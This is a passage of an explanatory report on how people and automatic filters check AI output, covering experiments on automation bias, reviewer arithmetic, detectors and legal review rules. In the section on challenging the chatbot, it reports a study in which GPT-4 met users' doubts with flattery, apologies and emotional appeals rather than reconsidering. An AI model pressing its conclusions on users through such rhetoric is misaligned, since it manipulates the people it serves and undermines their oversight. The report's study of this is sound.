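The second experiment gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 GPT-4 answers each, again 75% correct, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. One group also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. The group with the list judged 73% of the answers correctly and the group without it 74%, so neither did better than if they had accepted every answer. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

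Participants with an accuracy of 74% may still have corrected some wrong answers through their research, while rejecting a similar number of right ones. But the result casts serious doubt on the advice to "check it online" in a field the user doesn't know. Searching for the terms in a plausible wrong answer turns up pages that use those terms, and a layperson may take this as confirmation.

### Challenging the chatbot

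Some users question the chatbot instead. In "GenAI as a Power Persuader", a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Warwick, this led to "persuasion bombing". Axios mentions the study in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, and Walsh describes it for MIT's business school in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

The researchers analysed conversations containing 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to validate GPT-4's output. Their task was to study a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. When a consultant questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically responded with more statistics and detail in its favour. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but did not change its conclusion. After further challenges, it used a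 wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. One reply blamed the user for not supplying financial data.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. The figure of 72 may include only those who tried to validate the output.

The study is good evidence of how GPT-4 responded to doubt, but it doesn't measure how many consultants changed their minds because of the rhetoric. That would require randomly giving some of them neutral replies. The education researcher Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If the task had none, it would be reasonable for GPT-4 to defend its recommendation.

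His second objection is probably mistaken. Boston Consulting Group's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* (2023) describes an experiment with 758 consultants in which the business problem did have a right answer. The persuasion study probably draws on that experiment, since many of the same researchers ran both. Consultants who used GPT-4 on this problem were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those who didn't. His first objection is stronger, because developers have since retrained their models many times. Newer chatbots may also make the opposite mistake and give up a correct answer as soon as the user objects.

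When a user challenges a chatbot's answer, the reply comes from the same model that gave it, as happened in *Mata v. Avianca*. Walsh reports advice to check facts outside the chat.

### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Someone who forms a view first has something to compare the chatbot's answer with. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared answering before and after seeing the chatbot's analysis, using 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with theirs. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered first and revised after seeing the analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first.

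The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for the patient. This is expected when a model is usually right, as this one was. The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show whether answering first protects people from wrong advice, the main reason to recommend answering first. Ziadeh and Knoche cite other studies in which people who formed a hypothesis first used AI more appropriately and decided more accurately.

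Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' answers can influence the model. When the physician answered first, the model received the physician's diagnoses along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the model's analysis, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had analysed the case first. Users who want an independent second opinion are therefore better off leaving the first opinion out of the prompt.

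### Signals of uncertainty

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the best result for an intervention against planted errors. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult GPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different model families.

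The physicians who saw both signals, the general accuracy figure and the light, scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or large. The trial tested the signals together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The light is the more likely cause, because a general accuracy figure doesn't show which of the six recommendations to doubt. But the light relies on three models, and it would be green if all three shared the error.

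### Linked sources

Links to sources let people checking a chatbot's answer read the evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested such links with 46 physicians, nearly all experienced in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 skin-disease questions, then saw answers from CORA, a system that retrieves and cites medical texts, and could revise their own. They also judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The errors in CORA's answers were produced by the model, which makes them more realistic than planted ones.

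The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the sources was sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who checked found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct initial answer in 15 of 23 cases.

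These 23 cases are a small sample, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the supporting sources. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the source more generously. The physicians in the study also had to rate every source, whereas physicians outside a study may not open the links at all.

### Explanations and warnings

Explanations have worked less well. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of an AI model that read chest X-rays. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the model also highlighted the parts of the image behind its prediction. The difference between the two could be due to chance. Some highlights marked areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians.

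General warnings don't seem to be enough, although few of these experiments isolate their effect. A warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help readers choose which ones to check. Recchia and colleagues told every participant that the model was sometimes wrong, and the physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output. In Boston Consulting Group's experiment, a short training session on using GPT-4 may have done harm. About 60% of the consultants who received it solved the problem, compared with about 70% of those who used GPT-4 without the training.

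### When checking is easier than solving

An explanation can help a checker only if it makes the answer easier to verify than to work out from scratch. Solving a maze, for example, may take minutes, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. In maze experiments that Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023, explanations that made checking much easier than solving reduced people's reliance on wrong answers.

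Chatbot explanations often don't make an answer easier to check. Suppose a chatbot recommends 360 mg of a drug for a child and explains that the dose is 20 mg per kilogram and the child weighs 18 kg. A nurse can immediately check the multiplication and the weight. But if the right dose is 15 mg per kilogram, the error is in the one number the explanation doesn't support, and the nurse has to look it up, just as they would without an explanation. A link to the right line of a dosing table would help more than a longer explanation.

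The cost of checking also explains why careful people stop. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and an error that gets through costs an hour to put right. Checking an answer then saves, on average,

$$0.05\times0.80\times60=2.4\ \text{minutes}$$

A check that takes longer than this isn't worthwhile. If the model improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, the limit falls to 29 seconds. It would be reasonable to stop checking a routine email at that point, but not a child's dose, because a dosing error could do much more harm than the loss of an hour. But the habit may carry over from emails to doses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

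### Which errors people catch and which they miss

People are best at catching visible errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote computer code. They readily identified faults that made an automatic check fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Many had done some checking, but it was too general to have revealed the fault.

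Contradictions in a model's answers can also reveal errors. Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer to a question the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant drew contradictory statements out of the model, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions depends on the model being inconsistent, so it will catch less as models improve. It will miss false claims that a model has learned thoroughly, because the model will repeat them however the user asks.

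Errors within a person's own knowledge are also easier to catch. When CORA gave a wrong answer that none of the sources seemed to support, the physicians using it kept 92% of their correct answers. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. They concluded that participants had probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, which works well as long as people know things the model doesn't.

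Plausible errors in details, such as a wrong dose, date or legal rule, are much harder to catch, and a source on the same subject can seem to confirm them. The physicians who abandoned correct answers had relevant training and could read the cited text.

Omissions are even harder to notice. Wu and colleagues tested 20 LLMs and four specialised medical AI tools on the kind of cases they gave to physicians. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The share of omissions may be somewhat too high, because the automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it.

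To notice an omission, a checker has to know what should be there. Axios describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students revised their own notes on a patient using an AI draft. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long the symptoms had lasted, but the students' notes generally stayed as good as before. The students had their own notes to compare with the draft. A doctor who later reads only the AI's version would have to think to ask how long the symptoms had lasted.

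## Checking procedures and the errors they leave

People missed some errors in nearly every experiment, so an organisation that relies on human checking has to decide who reads which outputs and what software does beforehand. Some errors will get through whatever it decides, but it can use simple arithmetic to estimate roughly how many, and what it would cost to catch more.

### Five arrangements for the same 10,000 sentences

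The table describes a hypothetical batch of 10,000 machine-translated sentences, of which 200 (2%) are seriously wrong. A bilingual reviewer spends 30 seconds on each sentence and catches 70% of the serious errors, which is near the top of the range in the post-editing experiments. All the numbers in the table are invented or calculated from invented ones.

| Arrangement | Sentences read | Hours | Serious errors left |
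|---|---|---|---|
| Correction after complaints | 0 | 0 | 194 |
| Review of a random sample | 1,000 | 8 | 186 |
| Review of sentences that software flags | 2,000 | 17 | 95 |
| Review of every sentence | 10,000 | 83 | 60 |
| Two successive reviews of every sentence | 20,000 | 167 | 18 to 60 |

Reviewing everything once removes 140 errors and leaves 60. The reviewer may also add errors. If they introduced a serious error into one in every 1,000 correct sentences, the total would rise to about 70.

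The figure of six errors caught through complaints assumes that readers notice 30% of the errors and report a tenth of those. By the time readers complain, they have already read the faulty sentence and perhaps acted on it. Complaints are more useful when an error recurs. For example, one complaint about a mistake in a chatbot's prepared reply can lead to a correction for every later customer.

In a random sample of 1,000 sentences from a batch of 10,000, a reviewer catches 14 of about 20 errors. Correcting these barely improves the batch, but the count helps to estimate its error rate. Fourteen errors in 1,000 sentences is a rate of 1.4%, which can be adjusted to 2% if the reviewer is known to catch 70% of errors. An organisation can measure that catch rate by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer marks. The resulting estimate of 200 errors in the whole batch is rough,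 with a 95% confidence interval of about 110 to 340, but it may be enough to decide whether the other 9,000 sentences need a review too.

Reviewers can find similar overall error rates and still disagree about individual errors. Lavie and colleagues report that two sets of annotators at WMT25 found overall error rates of 33.6% and 32.5% but often disagreed about how bad a particular passage was.

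### When two reviewers miss the same errors

If the second reviewer catches a share $c$ of the errors that the first one missed, the number left is

$$200\times0.30\times(1-c)$$

If the two reviewers miss errors independently, $c$ is 0.70 and 18 errors remain. If they miss exactly the same errors, $c$ is zero and all 60 remain, even though the second review takes 83 hours.

Two reviewers can miss the same errors without ever talking to each other, simply because some errors are harder to see. Suppose 100 of the 200 errors are easy, such as a clumsy or nonsensical phrase, and each reviewer catches 95% of them. The other 100 are fluent changes of meaning, and each reviewer catches 45%. The average is still 70%, and one review still leaves 60 errors. But after two reviews, the number left is

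$$100\times0.05^2+100\times0.55^2\approx30.5$$

Nearly all of these are changes of meaning.

Hard errors also make a common estimate of how many errors remain too low. For this estimate, two reviewers check the same text separately and compare their lists. If each finds 140 errors and 98 are on both lists, the estimated total is 140 × 140/98 = 200. With the mix of easy and hard errors, the lists would share about 110, which gives an estimate of roughly 177. Together the reviewers would have found about 170 different errors, so they would conclude that eight were left when there were about 30.

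A second reviewer with different knowledge helps more, because people with different backgrounds tend to leave different kinds of errors, as the two groups who edited French abstracts did. For a hospital leaflet, a translator followed by a bilingual pharmacist might leave fewer than 18 errors. It probably also helps if the second reviewer doesn't know what the first one approved, since people pay less attention to a sentence that someone has already passed.

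### What an automatic filter lets through

In the table, a quality estimation model flags 2,000 sentences, which contain 150 of the 200 errors. The reviewer catches 70% of those, or 105, and misses 45. The other 50 errors are in sentences the model didn't flag, so even a perfect reviewer would never see them. In total, 95 errors remain after review.

The remaining 1,850 flags are false alarms, and checking them takes more than 15 of the reviewer's 17 hours. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 12 of every 13 flagged sentences may start to skim.

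Lavie and colleagues tested how well automatic scorers detect catastrophic translations, defined as those to which a human annotator gave fewer than 10 points out of 100. Their measure, F1, is 100% for a scorer that flags every catastrophic passage and nothing else, and it falls with both misses and false alarms. For the invented filter it would be

$$F_1=\frac{2\times150}{2{,}000+200}\approx14\%$$

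where 150 is the number of correct flags, 2,000 the number of flags and 200 the number of errors. The real results for translations from English were:

| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Serbian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98% | 86% | 46% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 74% | 54% | 15% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 73% | 49% | 16% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 55% | 41% | 13% |
| Scorer that uses only the source text | 76% | 8% | 26% | 13% |

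The scorer in the last row is a useful baseline because it has no information about the translation. Its 76% in Arabic is the score you would get by flagging every passage if about 61% of them were catastrophic. CometKiwi's 84% is therefore much less impressive than it looks.

Many of the failed Arabic and Serbian translations used the wrong variety of the language or the wrong alphabet. A person notices this at once, but the automatic filter that helped choose systems for human judging had found no major problem with them. In Russian, even the second annotator did no better than the baseline. Catastrophic translations were probably rare in Russian, and a very low score may have reflected one annotator's opinion as much as the quality of the translation.

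These figures overstate how well the software works, because Lavie and colleagues set each scorer's threshold using the human scores it was supposed to predict. They also report that automatic scorers can rate fluent text too highly when its content is wrong, an error that human readers are also likely to miss. An automatic scorer is also a poor filter for a system that developers trained to score well on it. COMET-family scorers agreed better with people when Lavie and colleagues excluded systems that might have been trained this way.

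### Automatic checks of chatbot answers

For chatbot answers, developers use other signals to decide which ones need a person's attention.

One method asks the model the same question several times and compares what the answers mean. Suppose the bank's chatbot answers the question about the reversed top-up ten times. Four answers promise the money in three working days, three in five days, and three in ten working days or "two working weeks". A language model groups the answers by meaning, so the last two wordings count as one. The software then calculates the entropy of the groups, which measures how spread out they are:

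$$-(0.4\ln0.4+0.3\ln0.3+0.3\ln0.3)\approx1.09$$

If all ten answers meant the same thing, the entropy would be zero. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, an inconsistency that such a test would have detected.

Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published the best-known version, called semantic entropy, in *Nature* in 2024. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, when a wrong answer was randomly paired with a right one, the wrong answer had the higher entropy about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones give more consistent answers, so the method has less variation to measure. It also multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

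A second method compares each claim in the answer with the documents the chatbot retrieved. The detector that Thoresen and Smart trained does this token by token. Its F1 score for unsupported tokens, tested on planted errors, was 87% in Danish and 86% in German. The score depended heavily on the underlying model. EuroBERT, another multilingual encoder, scored 82% in Danish but only 48% in German after similar training.

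Scores from such tests look better than results in actual use would, because half of the test answers were false. If a detector caught 86% of wrong sentences and flagged 4% of correct ones, then in 10,000 sentences with 200 errors it would catch 172 errors, miss 28 and raise 392 false alarms. About seven in ten of its flags would be wrong, which is still far better than the filter in the earlier example. Translation filters have a harder task because they must compare texts in two languages.

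Claim checking examines only what the answer contains, so it can't detect omissions, no matter how accurate it becomes. To find an omission, software would have to go through the document and identify which points the answer should have included.

In the third method, a second model judges whether the answer is right. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 did this in the translation test above, and three models did it in the trial that showed physicians a green, amber or red light. But the second model has learned from much of the same text as the first. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that on one set of benchmark results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate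 models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

All three methods can pass the same error. Suppose the bank used to return reversed top-ups within three working days and now takes ten, but many web pages, including an old help page of its own, still give the old period. The chatbot answers "three working days" all ten times it is asked, so the entropy is zero. The retrieval system finds the old page, which supports the claim, and a second model trained on the same pages agrees. An employee who sees that the answer passed all three checks would then be less likely to look up the current rule, which is the only step that would have revealed the mistake.

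### What the law requires

The law does not require human review for most uses of chatbots and translation tools. Where it does, the value of the review depends on whether the reviewer has the skill and time to find errors and the authority to stop them.

The US federal regulation *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR) requires hospitals, insurers and other health organisations that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions about two antibiotics would clearly need this review.

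eCFR's *Definitions* requires such a translator to have demonstrated proficiency in both written languages and to be able to translate specialised vocabulary without changes, omissions or additions. A doctor who reads only English and checks a back-translation would not meet this standard, however carefully they did it. That seems right, given how many harmful errors back-translation can hide.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, the developer must design such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

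None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. Only the standard on quality management had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

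Even then, these duties probably won't apply to many translation tools. The Act's preamble lists translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that need not count as high-risk. The tool that mistranslated the Afghan woman's asylum statement might fit that description.

The trial with physicians trained in AI in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias also does little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on developers ("providers") doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That context includes workload, which the employer controls.

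The Act does require two reviewers for one kind of decision. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Checking separately makes the reviewers' mistakes more likely to be independent, and any one reviewer can block action on the match by not confirming it. But lawmakers can drop this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

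American courts have mostly reacted to invented citations. Since 15 June 2026, signing a court filing in Florida has meant vouching that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* sets this requirement for lawyers and people who represent themselves, whether or not they used AI. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

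The New York Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) includes a model rule that individual courts may adopt. The rule requires people who use AI in a document to review it carefully and to make sure independently that nothing in it is fabricated. Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal appeals court made human review mandatory for all filings that use AI.

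Few rules describe how to check AI output. *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a rule of the Shawnee County Courts in Kansas, requires checking with printed law reports, traditional legal databases or "other reliable means". Asking ChatGPT whether its own citation is real, as the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* did, would be very unlikely to satisfy that rule.

| Rule | Reviewer's skill | Time | Authority |
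|---|---|---|---|
| US health rule | Proficiency in both languages and the subject's vocabulary | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | "Necessary" competence and training | Not specified | Can reverse the output or stop the system |
| Florida court rule | Not specified | Not specified | The signer decides what to file |
| New York model rule | Must understand the AI tool's limits | Not specified | The signer decides what to file |

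None of the four rules sets a minimum time for checking. In the example, a hospital that allowed five seconds per sentence would finish the batch in 14 hours instead of 83, and could still report that a qualified translator had reviewed all of it. The health rule does require accurate translations, and the "necessary support" in the EU's law could include enough time, but probably no one would test either argument until a patient had been harmed. The court rules have less need for a minimum because anyone can look up a citation quickly and the signer is held responsible for mistakes.

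### Is selective review good enough?

The best argument for selective review is that reviewers' time is limited. In the example, a reviewer who checks every sentence spends 98% of the time on sentences without a serious error. Suppose an office has 83 hours of a reviewer's time and five such batches to publish. It could review one batch completely and catch 140 errors, or review the flagged sentences in all five and catch 525.

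Even with only one batch, the number of errors caught per hour falls quickly. Catching each error among the flagged sentences takes about ten minutes. Reading the other 8,000 sentences would take another 67 hours and catch 35 more errors, or nearly two hours for each. Few errors in product listings or internal emails are worth that much time.

For a medication leaflet, it is worth spending two hours to catch a serious error. Worse, a filter's misses aren't random, which the averages don't show. For example, quality estimation rated the mistranslated antibiotic instructions too favourably. Suppose 10 of the 200 errors are dangerous, but they read well and change a single detail, so the filter flags only three of them. Selective review would then leave about eight of the 10 uncorrected, compared with three under full review.

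Full review may also work less well when severe errors are very rare. In an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading translations is a different task, but a reviewer who finds one dangerous error a month could well lose vigilance in the same way. An organisation can plant errors to measure how many a reviewer catches, and this might also help keep the reviewer alert.

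Choosing texts for review by the harm an error could cause is safer than choosing them by a filter's confidence score. The US health rule requires review based on the importance and difficulty of the text, even when a filter gives a confident score. A hospital could have a translator read every sentence that contains a dose, a date or a "not", and use the filter for low-risk text such as directions to the car park.

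The sentences the filter passes still need a random check. A sample of 800 from the 8,000 unflagged sentences would contain about five serious errors, of which the reviewer would find three or four. A check of this size can show that the filter has stopped working, but it finds far too few errors to estimate how many of those the filter misses are dangerous. Reviewers could also use a larger sample to count patterns, such as a default to masculine forms, that they would not notice when reading one sentence at a time.
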